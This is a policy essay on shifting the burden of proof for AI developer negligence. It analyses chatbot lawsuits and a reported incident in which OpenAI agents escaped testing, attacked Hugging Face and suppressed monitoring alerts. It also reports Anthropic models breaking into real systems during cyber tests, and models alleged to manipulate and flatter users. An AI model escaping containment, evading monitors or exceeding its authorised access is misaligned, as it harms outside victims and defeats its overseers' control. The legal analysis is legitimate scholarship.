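The lawsuits over OpenAI's chatbot suggest that some victims can manage without a presumption of negligence. Adam Raine, a Californian, was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, according to 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT helped their son end his life, and that OpenAI rushed the safety evaluation of the underlying model, GPT-4o.

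MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that seven similar suits followed in November, all alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and prone to flattery. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally overruled the safety team. It quotes OpenAI safety researchers, who warned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and an employee who later described how the launch went ahead.

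The lawyers were able to make these unusually detailed claims about decisions inside a company without the help of a presumption because OpenAI's staff had talked. The families also had records of the conversations with the model, but OpenAI still held the test results, the internal warnings and the reasons for the schedule.

None of this clearly breaks a code commitment. Rushing an evaluation is a departure only if the code promised a minimum testing period or a test that was never run. OpenAI's framework has also focused on catastrophic dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and a skipped weapons test would have as little to do with a suicide as the missing pens had with the storm that drowned the sheep. The proposed rule therefore probably would not have helped the Raines, even though rushed safety work is one of their main accusations.

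Jane Doe's case is more closely tied to a published commitment. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that Doe is suing for negligence, among other claims, because ChatGPT allegedly fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. Police later arrested him, and he faced four felony counts. In Edelson's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), her lawyers point to OpenAI's risk-management framework and its published Model Specifications, which describe how its models should behave.

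A court would have to decide whether a model that strays from those specifications amounts to a departure by the developer. Usually it would not, because a departure is a failure by the developer, and OpenAI may have trained the model carefully without getting the behaviour it described. But if the framework promised to investigate reports of abuse, failing to do so would be a departure. Doe already has good evidence on that point, so the presumption would add little. She had reported the user herself, and OpenAI had called her report "extremely serious and troubling" in a letter.

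Jane Doe still needed more evidence. In *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), her lawyers asked the court for expedited discovery, meaning faster access than usual to the other side's evidence, only days after filing the complaint. A presumption might have led OpenAI to produce that evidence without an order.

State governments face the same limit. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, two of Florida's ten counts against OpenAI are for negligence, so a presumption of breach could in principle apply to them. The Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief", which allows a party to allege what it reasonably suspects before it has proof.

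Alleging a fact is much easier than proving it, so these suits do not refute the second premise. They are also a biased sample, because the victims died or suffered serious harm, the cases attracted publicity, and campaigning lawyers took them on. Many claims are now part of a single coordinated proceeding in California, including one that a mental-health author filed in May 2026, as Tech Observer reports. Coordination lets claimants share the expense. If proving breach costs $1 million, 25 claimants could pay $40,000 each.

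A hospital that is the only victim of its accident has nobody to share the cost of a lawsuit with, and it cannot count on a leak, since journalists have little reason to look into one skipped test. Court records also leave out people who might have sued over smaller losses but never did. The second premise, that victims cannot prove fault unaided, is therefore probably true of isolated victims with moderate losses, and often false of people who can join a group or whose injuries are serious enough for a lawyer to invest in the case. That is a reason to limit the presumption, or at least to expect it to help mostly in cases that would otherwise never reach a court.

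### What happened at Hugging Face and who had the evidence

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face tests the same premise where the victim is a company. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Xinhua reports Hugging Face's statement that five customer datasets were accessed but that the company found no other effect on its customers' models and applications.

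Victims can rarely obtain evidence like METR's account of the incident. METR (2026) reports that two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They focused on the week from July 7 to July 13 and on understanding the models' behaviour. OpenAI redacted parts of the report, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted.

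That investigation helps a claimant show what the agents did, but it helps less in showing whether OpenAI took reasonable care. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes the most damaging allegation, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had got out of the test environment. OpenAI reportedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Evidence of who saw which warning would be in OpenAI's records.

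Even the state has struggled to get those records. California Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta says OpenAI answered his office's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded more openness (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

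OpenAI disputes this picture. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. It published a technical report on August 26 alongside the independent ones, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI had left some matters undisclosed. If a state attorney general with a subpoena has obtained so little, an ordinary victim would do worse before suing. After suing, though, a claimant can ask a judge to compel disclosure, so the gap may be narrower by trial.

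The rule would not have changed California's own case, because the state is not suing for negligence. The state has also described the broken commitment less precisely than the rule would require. Bonta alleges generally that OpenAI failed to comply with "its own internal policies", and an unpublished policy is not a safety code. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, says more specifically that the state alleges OpenAI did not implement the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for.

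### Incidents at other developers

The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been given the impression that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

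A victim of one of these intrusions would struggle to identify a broken commitment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not set a threshold for cyberattacks, and a mistake in setting up a test may not breach any code. Because there was no clear departure, the proposed rule would have changed nothing. If Anthropic's staff made the mistake, though, it looks like fairly ordinary carelessness. The company's published admission would be useful evidence, and the victim might also be able to rely on the model's behaviour itself.

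Public sources list such events but explain them poorly. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups ask a California court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The incidents they cite include an attempt on a university's digital library and access to an Australian government health database. They support each with news reports, which are enough to establish that something went wrong. A negligence claimant would also have to show what a careful developer would have done, and a presumption helps with this only if the claimant can identify a departure from the code.

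| Dispute | Identifiable broken commitment | Who held the key evidence | Effect of the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine and similar suits | Doubtful: hurried testing, no clear clause | Families have the conversations, OpenAI has the test records | Probably none |
| Doe | Possible, depending on what the framework promised about reports of abuse | Doe has OpenAI's reply, OpenAI has its account records | Small |
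| California against OpenAI | Alleged: continuous monitoring | OpenAI, apart from what it and METR published | None, because the state does not sue for negligence |
| A claim by Hugging Face | Alleged: continuous monitoring | Hugging Face has its own logs, OpenAI has the rest | Possibly significant on breach |
| A victim of Anthropic's test incidents | None evident | Anthropic, apart from what it published | Probably none |

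### What it costs a developer to show care

The third premise is that a careful developer can prove its care cheaply. This is plausible when the dispute is about one decision and someone recorded the reasons. SB 53 may create more such records because, as O'Melveny explains, it requires large developers to let employees report certain risks and violations anonymously through an internal channel. A developer that investigated and answered those reports would have evidence to show a jury.

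Reconstructing what hundreds of agents did, and what the staff could have known, is more expensive. OpenAI had to investigate its own systems and let outsiders onto its premises, and it still faced complaints that it had left things out. The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log misbehaviour systematically and to let independent researchers examine the root causes of the worst cases. Developers that did this routinely would find it much easier to rebut a presumption, because most of the work would be finished before anyone sued.

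If the third premise is true, it can make up for the weakness of the first. In the earlier scenario, 180 negligent and 350 careful developers had departed from their codes. If 90 per cent of the careful ones can prove their care and 20 per cent of the negligent ones wrongly persuade a jury that they were careful, 144 negligent developers and 35 careful ones fail to rebut the presumption. About 80 per cent of judgments against developers are then correct. A departure that the developer cannot explain is therefore strong evidence of negligence, even though the departure alone was weak evidence.

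This result depends on careful developers having good records. If only half of them can prove their care, 175 careful developers lose along with the 144 negligent ones, and most judgments against developers are wrong. More than about 59 per cent must be able to prove it for most of those judgments to be right. A wealthy company with good lawyers may also persuade juries more often than it should. If half the negligent developers persuade juries that they were careful, judgments against developers are still usually right, but 90 of the 180 negligent ones avoid liability. None of these rates is known either, but the calculations suggest that the rule suits developers with established record-keeping better than a small laboratory whose staff make decisions in conversation.

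### The Hugging Face claim from departure to verdict

Suppose Hugging Face sues OpenAI for negligence, and the court applies the proposed rule and shifts the burden of persuasion on breach to OpenAI. The table lists the support for each step and what Hugging Face would still have to prove or OpenAI would have to disprove.

| Step | What supports it | What is unproved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had a relevant promise in force | Its Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment in some internal uses | Whether the framework's conditions applied to this model during testing |
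| OpenAI departed from the promise | Reports that it was not monitoring the model | Which other checks were running |
| The harm was the kind the clause guards against | Agents attacked an outside company without permission | Whether a framework about mass catastrophe covers a smaller intrusion |
| OpenAI was careless | Presumed if the earlier steps hold, and supported by alleged warning signs | OpenAI's reasons and its knowledge at the time |
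| The lapse caused the loss | The attack went on for days | How quickly OpenAI would have noticed and acted |
| Hugging Face suffered damage that negligence law covers | Agents entered its systems and five customer datasets | The size of the loss, and whether it is purely economic |

The promise applies only to large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity, so a court could decide the case on whether the promise applied before considering whether OpenAI took reasonable care. If OpenAI had honestly rated its model lower, Hugging Face would have to prove that the rating was careless.

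OpenAI could also argue that evaluating a model is not the same as using it. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that in August the company asked legislators to extend monitoring under the statute from the period after deployment to training and evaluation as well. Hugging Face would correctly answer that a gap in the statute proves nothing about the framework, but the request does suggest that the rules on testing were less clear than those on release.

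If the court finds a departure, OpenAI must prove that it was careful. Pusateri's argument that every major laboratory has identified the same challenge is a version of the custom defence. It could persuade a jury that no laboratory could have solved the problem. But it also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, and Bonta says the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A jury could reasonably ask why OpenAI left a capable model unmonitored when it knew of the risk.

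Hugging Face might win on breach without the presumption. It could argue that OpenAI had no working monitor on the model, allegedly missed earlier signs and learned of the attack from its victim, which is probably enough to reach a jury under ordinary negligence law. The presumption would matter if OpenAI's internal records were incomplete, or if the experts disagreed so evenly that the jury could not decide. In either case OpenAI, rather than Hugging Face, would lose on breach.

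The presumption does not help victims prove causation, on which the evidence is mixed. Monitoring prevents harm only if it raises an alarm and somebody responds in time. California says the attack lasted about two and a half days, long enough for a person to notice an alarm and shut the agents down. But Boone reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI later admitted that some agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Their warning is about future agents, so it is of limited help to OpenAI in a dispute about events in July.

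Whether Hugging Face can prove causation can depend on whether OpenAI's chances to stop the agents were independent. Suppose that monitoring would have given OpenAI two chances, one when the earlier signs appeared and one during the attack, each with a 40 per cent probability of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent, and Hugging Face proves causation. If the same weakness would have defeated both, for example because nobody was reading the alerts, the probability stays near 40 per cent and Hugging Face loses. The figures are invented, but a jury would still have to decide whether OpenAI's staff would have missed both chances for the same reason.

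Causation could also limit what Hugging Face recovers. If monitoring would have ended the attack after one day, Hugging Face can recover only for what happened afterwards, and it would have had to investigate a serious break-in anyway. Much of its loss probably consists of staff time, outside experts and the work of securing its systems again. A court might treat those costs as property damage, but if it treated them as pure economic loss, the claim could fail even though OpenAI had been found in breach.

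## How shifting the burden of proof changes spending on precaution

A presumption of negligence might prevent some accidents as well as help their victims, because a developer that expects to pay damages for carelessness has a reason to be careful. Economic theory is fairly clear about when this works. There is much less evidence about how real defendants respond, and most of it concerns doctors.

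### When care pays for itself

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm after its release, and a $35 million programme of testing and monitoring would cut that chance to 6 per cent. The programme reduces expected harm by $40 million, so it is worth its cost to society. But a developer that thinks only about liability compares the cost with the fall in its own expected liability. If victims win after 30 per cent of accidents without the programme and 5 per cent with it, the developer expects to pay them $30 million without the programme and $3 million with it. The programme saves the developer only $27 million in liability, so it will skip it.

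The table uses invented rates to compare this with two versions of a presumption and with strict liability, under which the developer pays no matter how careful it was.

| Rule | Careless developer pays after | Careful developer pays after | Expected liability without care | Expected liability with care | Care saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden of proof | 30% of accidents | 5% of accidents | $30 million | $3 million | $27 million |
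| Presumption, rebuttal works | 80% | 25% | $80 million | $15 million | $65 million |
| Presumption, rebuttal cannot tell the two apart | 80% | 80% | $80 million | $48 million | $32 million |
| Strict liability | 100% | 100% | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million |

Taking care lowers a developer's expected liability by preventing some accidents and by giving it a better defence when others occur. If rebuttal separates careful developers from careless ones, the prevented accidents save $32 million and the better defence saves $33 million, so the developer pays for the programme. If it doesn't, the developer saves only the $32 million, which does not cover the cost. A presumption therefore does less for safety when juries apply it without really considering the developer's evidence than when a careful developer can rebut it.

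The $65 million saving creates the opposite problem, because the programme is worth only $40 million to society. Suppose the only version on sale is a more elaborate one that costs $55 million and prevents no more accidents. The developer would buy it to save $65 million, and society would lose $15 million.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that uncertainty about the legal standard can lead defendants to take too little care or too much. In one of their examples, a railway decides how much to spend on stopping sparks that might set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway has too little reason to take care if it may escape liability, but it may have too much if a little more care improves its chance of paying no damages.

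Calfee and Craswell's analysis also suggests raising damages instead of shifting the burden. The traditional advice is to divide damages by the probability of liability, so that a defendant who pays 30 per cent of the time pays about 3.3 times the loss. Calfee and Craswell show that this multiplier is too high when defendants pay for the whole loss. In the example, it would make care worth $90 million to the developer, while damages of about one and a half times the loss would make care worth $40 million. With the lower multiplier, a careful developer would expect to pay about $4 million, compared with $15 million under the presumption. Higher damages are therefore a serious alternative to a presumption for claims that victims can already afford to bring. They do less for a victim who cannot find evidence of breach.

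A presumption based on a safety code also directs spending towards whatever the code promises. If the developer never promised the testing programme, the ordinary rates apply and it skips the programme. If it promised a test that turns out to be useless, it still has a reason to run it. Suppose omitting the test would raise a careful developer's chance of paying after an accident from 5 to 25 per cent. With a 6 per cent chance of a $1 billion accident, omitting it would add $12 million to the developer's expected liability, so the developer would spend up to that amount on the useless test. Developers can also respond by promising less in their codes.

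### What the example assumes about causation

The 80 per cent rate assumes that victims can prove causation as well as breach. But the programme would have prevented only 40 per cent of the careless developer's accidents, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard. If a court had no other evidence about what caused a particular accident, the victim would lose and the careless developer would pay nothing, whoever had the burden of proof on breach.

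Better evidence would not entirely solve this. Suppose courts could identify exactly which accidents the programme would have prevented, and awarded damages only for those. The careless developer's expected liability would then be at most $40 million, and if victims won 80 per cent of those claims, it would be $32 million. The developer would still skip the programme. Calfee and Craswell similarly find that when defendants pay only for the extra harm their violation caused, uncertainty leads to too little care and never to too much.

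A presumption of breach therefore has its full effect on spending only if courts are lenient about proof of causation. Ramakrishnan reports that they often are. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular type of accident, and that type of accident then happens, the jury may find that the negligence caused it. This reasoning fits well when a developer skips a cyberattack test and a break-in follows.

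Ramakrishnan adds that claimants usually get this leeway by making a strong showing on breach. A claimant who relies on the presumption may have proved only a broken promise, so a judge could reasonably be less generous. The presumption may therefore affect spending less than its effect on breach alone suggests.

### Why the burden would not matter in a perfect court

In 1997 Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier showed that the burden of proof does not affect precaution if the parties can obtain complete evidence and courts never make mistakes. Economists call this the neutrality result. In the example, the developer would then pay damages after an accident only if it had been careless. Care would save it $100 million under either rule, so it would pay for the programme. Hay and Spier preferred to leave the burden on victims because careful defendants then never have to spend money proving their care.

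Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2022), in *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?*, dropped the assumption that the parties can always prove what happened. In the simplest version of their model, courts never hold a careful defendant liable under the ordinary rule, but victims sometimes fail to prove that a careless defendant was careless. With the example's figures, taking care then saves a developer money only if victims can prove carelessness more than 35 per cent of the time. Under a presumption of negligence that careless developers can never rebut, taking care saves money even if careful developers can never rebut it either, because a careful developer expects to pay $60 million and a careless one $100 million.

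As proof becomes harder, ordinary negligence becomes more like no liability, and a presumption of negligence becomes more like strict liability. This is the best theoretical argument for a presumption against frontier developers, whose decisions outsiders can rarely see. But according to Guerra and colleagues, the result holds only if missing evidence causes more mistakes than false evidence does. If careless developers can easily persuade courts that they were careful, a presumption may weaken the incentive to take care.

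They think the other side's cross-examination and experts limit this danger. That protection is weaker for AI, since Ramakrishnan expects claimants to struggle to find independent experts. It will matter a good deal whether courts insist on records the developer made at the time, which are harder to invent than later explanations.

### How a presumption changes what the parties disclose

Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, treat deterrence as the difference between a careless party's chance of having to pay and a careful party's chance. The rule that maximises this difference makes the defendant pay whenever the evidence is more likely to arise if the defendant was careless than if the defendant was careful. Suppose, as before, that 60 per cent of careless developers and 50 per cent of careful ones depart from their codes. A departure is poor evidence that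 a particular developer was careless, but counting it against the developer still increases deterrence slightly.

Shifting the burden of proof to developers also leads to more judgments against careful ones. In *Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, Demougin and Fluet argue that the American standard of proof suits a legal system that puts incentives first, while the higher standard in continental Europe gives more weight to avoiding mistakes. A legislature that mainly wants to prevent accidents could therefore accept a looser link between departing from a code and being at fault than one that mainly wants correct verdicts.

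A formal rule may be necessary even if judges are good at interpreting evidence, because the outcome can depend on what the court expects. Suppose the hospital can prove only that the developer skipped the test. If the court expects careful developers to produce their records, it will treat a developer's silence as a sign of something to hide. The hospital then wins, and hospitals in its position will sue. If the court instead expects claims with so little evidence to fail, developers have no reason to produce anything, so the court can infer nothing from their silence. The hospital then loses, and others do not bother suing.

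Each pattern sustains itself, so a court can get stuck in the worse one. Putting the burden on the developer moves everyone to the pattern in which records are disclosed. Demougin and Fluet warn that courts can also be too lenient with claimants, in which case claimants should bear the burden.

*A Theory of Legal Presumptions* (Bernardo, Talley and Welch, 1999) also considers the cost of lawsuits. Presumptions that strongly favour defendants can block lawsuits, but they encourage people to neglect their work. Presumptions that strongly favour claimants have the opposite effects. The best choice depends on how much the defendant's effort matters to society, how much it costs to sue, and how much easier it is for a diligent defendant to mount a defence than for a negligent one.

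A companion paper, Bernardo and Talley (1999), in *A Note on Presumptions with Sequential Litigation*, gives the formula for the claimant's chance of winning as

*P* / (*P* + *bD*).

Here *P* is the evidence the claimant presents, *D* is the evidence the defendant presents, and *b* is the weight the court gives the defendant's evidence. If both sides present the same amount and *b* is 1, the claimant has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If a presumption cuts *b* to a quarter, the chance rises to 80 per cent.

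Bernardo and Talley assume that helpful evidence costs careless defendants more, because it has to contradict what they did. As *b* falls, careless defendants stop defending themselves while careful ones continue, which is the result a legislature wants. If *b* falls much further, careful defendants stop too, and courts no longer distinguish them from careless ones. A presumption should therefore be strong enough to make a careless developer settle, but not so strong that a careful one stops presenting its test results.

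The model concerns an employer suing an employee, with no accident victim and no safety code, so it doesn't estimate how much shifting the burden of proof would change spending on precaution here. Shifting the burden of persuasion at the ordinary standard of proof seems much less likely to cause excessive spending than requiring clear and convincing evidence of care.

### Releases that a presumption might discourage

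Kaplow (2012) argues in *Burden of Proof* that the burden of proof should be set by weighing deterrence against chilling, the loss of useful activity when people fear that courts will wrongly hold them liable. Kaplow compares this to a decision about surgery. A sensible doctor would not operate just because a disease was more likely than not, but would also consider how much the operation would help a sick patient and harm a healthy one.

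The same kind of calculation can count against the presumption. Suppose a release would earn the developer $45 million before it pays for care or liability, and would give users $60 million in benefits that the developer cannot charge for. With the testing programme, the total benefits of $105 million exceed the programme's cost and the expected harm by $10 million. Under the ordinary burden, the developer releases the model without the programme and makes $15 million, and society gains $5 million. Under a presumption that careful developers can rebut, a careful release would lose the developer $5 million and a careless one would lose it $35 million. The developer therefore cancels the release, and society gains nothing.

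If the same model earned the developer $100 million, the presumption would work as intended, because the developer would make $50 million by releasing it carefully and $20 million by releasing it carelessly. So the danger is greatest for models that benefit the public far more than they benefit the company, such as a free model for medical research. Ramakrishnan makes a related point about vaccines, citing research that found the industry recovered after Congress shielded manufacturers from liability.

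Even a careful developer expects to pay $15 million under the presumption, against $3 million under the ordinary burden of proof. Guerra and colleagues compare this to a tax on the activity. They see some merit in it because a developer that avoids liability by taking care still imposes $60 million of expected harm on others, and so tends to release too many models. Whether the tax is desirable depends on whether the harm developers don't pay for exceeds the benefits they aren't paid for, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either for frontier AI.

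### Harm too large to pay for

Liability cannot threaten a company with losses greater than its assets. The largest frontier developers could pay damages of $1 billion, but a disaster could cost far more. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety regime costing $10 million would reduce the chance of disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. An advanced regime costing $50 million would reduce it to 0.5 per cent, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million to 0.1 per cent. The comprehensive regime would be best for society, because it would reduce expected harm to $200 million, compared with $2 billion under the basic one.

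Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue that negligence gives a developer facing insolvency a better reason to take care than strict liability does. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything after a disaster however careful it was, but under negligence it may keep its assets if it convinces a jury that it took reasonable precautions. The table tests this argument by treating the advanced regime as careful and the basic one as careless, using the liability rates from the earlier example. Each total is the cost of the regime plus expected liability, with liability capped at $5 billion per disaster.

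| Rule | Total cost of the basic regime | Total cost of the advanced regime | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden of proof | $25 million | $51 million | Basic |
| Presumption, rebuttal works | $50 million | $56 million | Basic |
| Strict liability | $60 million | $75 million | Basic |
| Negligence in a court that makes no mistakes | $60 million | $50 million | Advanced |

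The figures support Ramakrishnan's argument only if courts judge care accurately. If courts make the usual mistakes, ordinary negligence does worse than strict liability because careless developers often escape liability. The presumption comes closer than either to making the advanced regime worthwhile, but still falls $6 million short. Insolvency is therefore a reason to prefer a presumption that careful developers can rebut over one they cannot.

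No rule in the table would lead the developer to buy the comprehensive regime. With no safety regime at all, it faces a 2 per cent chance of losing $5 billion, so fear of liability could never make it spend more than $100 million. Risks of this size require something in addition to liability, such as a law that requires developers to carry insurance or hold capital, or direct regulation. Ramakrishnan favours regulation because ordinary liability does too little to deter catastrophic risk.

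Liability can increase the danger after an accident. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment may, in Ramakrishnan's phrase, "gamble for resurrection" by racing to build a more profitable model before the case ends, since it would go bankrupt anyway. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence reduces this effect a little, because the developer might still win the first case and would not want to look reckless to the jury. A presumption of negligence would weaken that restraint by making a loss more likely, a drawback to weigh against the extra care it encourages before an accident.

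### Strict liability as the alternative

If developers can hide their carelessness, the simplest remedy might be to hold them liable without proof of fault. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, does this by declaring frontier development an abnormally dangerous activity. It applies when an AI model kills 100 people, seriously injures 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes more than $1 billion of property damage.

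All the frontier developers that contributed to the model would be jointly liable, and a developer that released the weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes. Customers and companies that build on the model would be exempt. The bill requires neither insurance nor capital, so victims of the largest disasters could win in court and still go unpaid.

The hospital's $3 million loss would probably fall below these thresholds, unless a court counted the disabled scanners as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill preserves other claims, including negligence, so a state could enact it for catastrophes and also adopt a presumption of negligence for smaller accidents.

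Gabriel Weil, the law professor who drew attention to the gap in criminal intent, argues for strict liability on broader grounds. By Ramakrishnan's account, Weil argues that courts in negligence cases ask which precaution the defendant should have added, but seldom whether it should have carried on the activity at all. If a model causes harm through behaviour that nobody could have predicted or prevented, the court has no missing precaution to identify, so a careful developer can keep releasing models without paying for the remaining accidents. In the example, the developer causes $60 million of expected harm per release and pays $3 million under the ordinary burden, or $15 million under the presumption. Strict liability would make it pay the full $60 million.

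Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid made the same point in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in a 1951 case about a woman struck in the road by a ball from a cricket ground. He said that if players could not use the ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer whose defence was that it could not have predicted its model would steal or encourage suicide.

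I find this persuasive for a single reckless release, but it does not fully address Weil's point about the number of releases. If courts find each release reasonable, the developer never pays for the accumulated harm. A presumption based on a code does even less to address this problem, because a developer that keeps its promises never triggers the presumption.

Ramakrishnan's stronger objection is that strict liability can discourage beneficial uses of AI. If a user asks for code that could be misused, a strictly liable developer has a reason to refuse even if the user is probably harmless, because it would pay for the misuse and gain little from the legitimate use. Weil would answer this by having governments subsidise AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about that request, and that a subsidy precise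 enough to do so would be very hard to run. Under negligence, judges can protect useful conduct by dismissing weak claims early.

The two also disagree about what developers would choose to find out. Any liability makes it risky to discover that a model is dangerous, because the discovery may become evidence of causation or grounds for punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability makes this worse in one respect. A developer can offer a model through its own servers, which log how people use it, or publish the weights, which leaves victims little chance of tracing an attack to the model. Publishing the weights reduces expected payments under strict liability, but under negligence the developer must also consider that a jury might think publication careless.

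A presumption gives developers another reason to keep records, because they need them to rebut it. Ramakrishnan would strengthen this incentive with extra damages for developers that fail to look for and disclose harm. The presumption is weaker than extra damages because it encourages developers to keep records about the promised precaution but leaves them free not to investigate other dangers.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) claims that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. The example supports this when the developer can afford to pay for the harm, since care costs $35 million and saves $40 million. In that case, strict liability gives exactly the right incentive, and no jury has to judge the developer's care. Its main weaknesses are that developers may be insolvent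 and may not be paid for all the benefits their models provide. The choice between strict liability and a presumption therefore depends on how large the harm is and how much of the model's value the developer can capture.

### Evidence on presumptions themselves

Guerra and colleagues wrote in 2022 that whether presumptions change precaution "is ultimately an empirical question", and offered their predictions as hypotheses to test. Europe has plenty of such presumptions. German law has presumed since 1909 that the driver of a vehicle is at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, and has made its keeper liable almost regardless of fault. Italian law has presumed since 1942 that both drivers in a collision are equally to blame. But these rules apply nationwide and took effect alongside many other changes in cars, roads and insurance, so it is difficult to isolate their effect on driving.

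The most direct evidence that Guerra and colleagues cite concerns record-keeping. Preliminary research by Parisi and others suggests that presumptions of negligence in some European countries have encouraged drivers to install dashboard cameras, which can show that they were driving properly. Insurers helped by offering discounts for the cameras. If developers responded the same way, they would keep better logs, which investigators could learn from even if the developers took no more care. However, developers decide which tests to run and which conversations to write down, so their records could be more selective than a dashboard camera's footage.

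Chinese malpractice law is a closer legal parallel. In 2002 the Supreme People's Court required hospitals accused of malpractice to disprove both fault and causation. The Tort Liability Law, in force from 2010, returned most of that burden to patients, but kept a presumption of fault against hospitals that break official rules on diagnosis and treatment or conceal or falsify records. This remaining presumption resembles the proposed rule, except that public authorities write the standards. The 2002 change is hard to use for measuring precaution because it applied to the whole country at once and left no comparison group. In American medicine, res ipsa loquitur covers so few kinds of accidents, such as instruments left inside a patient, that studying it could tell us little about care in general.

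Jurors may not respond much to a shift in the burden of persuasion. In a 1985 study by the psychologists Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton, mock jurors' verdicts in civil cases changed with the standard of proof when the instructions expressed it as a percentage, but not when they described it in the usual legal words. The study tested how much proof jurors require, not which side has to provide it. Still, if jurors pay little attention to such wording, shifting the burden of persuasion will affect developers mainly through the judge's decisions before the verdict and the settlements that follow from them.

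### Evidence on liability in general

There are better studies of whether liability changes behaviour at all. In a 2013 paper, the economist and lawyer Michael Frakes studied the many American states that had stopped judging doctors in malpractice cases by the customs of their own area and adopted a national standard. Because states switched at different times, he could compare those that had switched with those that had not. After a switch, the gap between a state's use of various treatments and tests and the national rate shrank by 30 to 50 per cent, so doctors seem to adjust to what the law expects of them. Frakes found no accompanying change in patients' health.

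In 2016 Frakes and Anupam Jena studied quality of care more directly, using hospital discharge records and measures such as avoidable hospital admissions. Care seemed to improve when the law began to expect a higher standard, and it did not measurably worsen when the law accepted a lower one or when states capped damages. This suggests that a demanding standard can raise the quality of care and that weakening liability does less harm than critics of such reforms fear. But the study examined changes in the standard and in damages, and patients had to prove negligence throughout, so the findings are not direct evidence about a presumption.

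Two studies of safe harbours, which protect doctors who follow clinical guidelines, come closer to the legal role of a code. In the 1990s Maine let doctors in a few specialties, including anaesthesia and obstetrics, use compliance with official guidelines as a defence, but did not let patients use a violation to prove negligence. Doctors hardly ever raised the defence, so the project produced little evidence about the rule's effect on lawsuits or care. In 2014 Allen Kachalia and colleagues reviewed more than 200 malpractice claims from Oregon and found that a similar rule would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favour in about 1 per cent. They thought the rule might do more good by persuading doctors to follow guidelines and so avoid injuries.

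These results are a reason to expect little from a code-based presumption in court. Guidelines seldom settled the disputed point, even in medicine, which has a huge written literature and familiar procedures. Frontier safety codes cover fewer situations in vaguer language, and most current disputes over chatbots and escaped agents involve no clear departure from a code. But people may respond more strongly to the presumption's penalty for departing from a code than to a safe harbour's reward for complying with one, and the medical studies do not test that difference.

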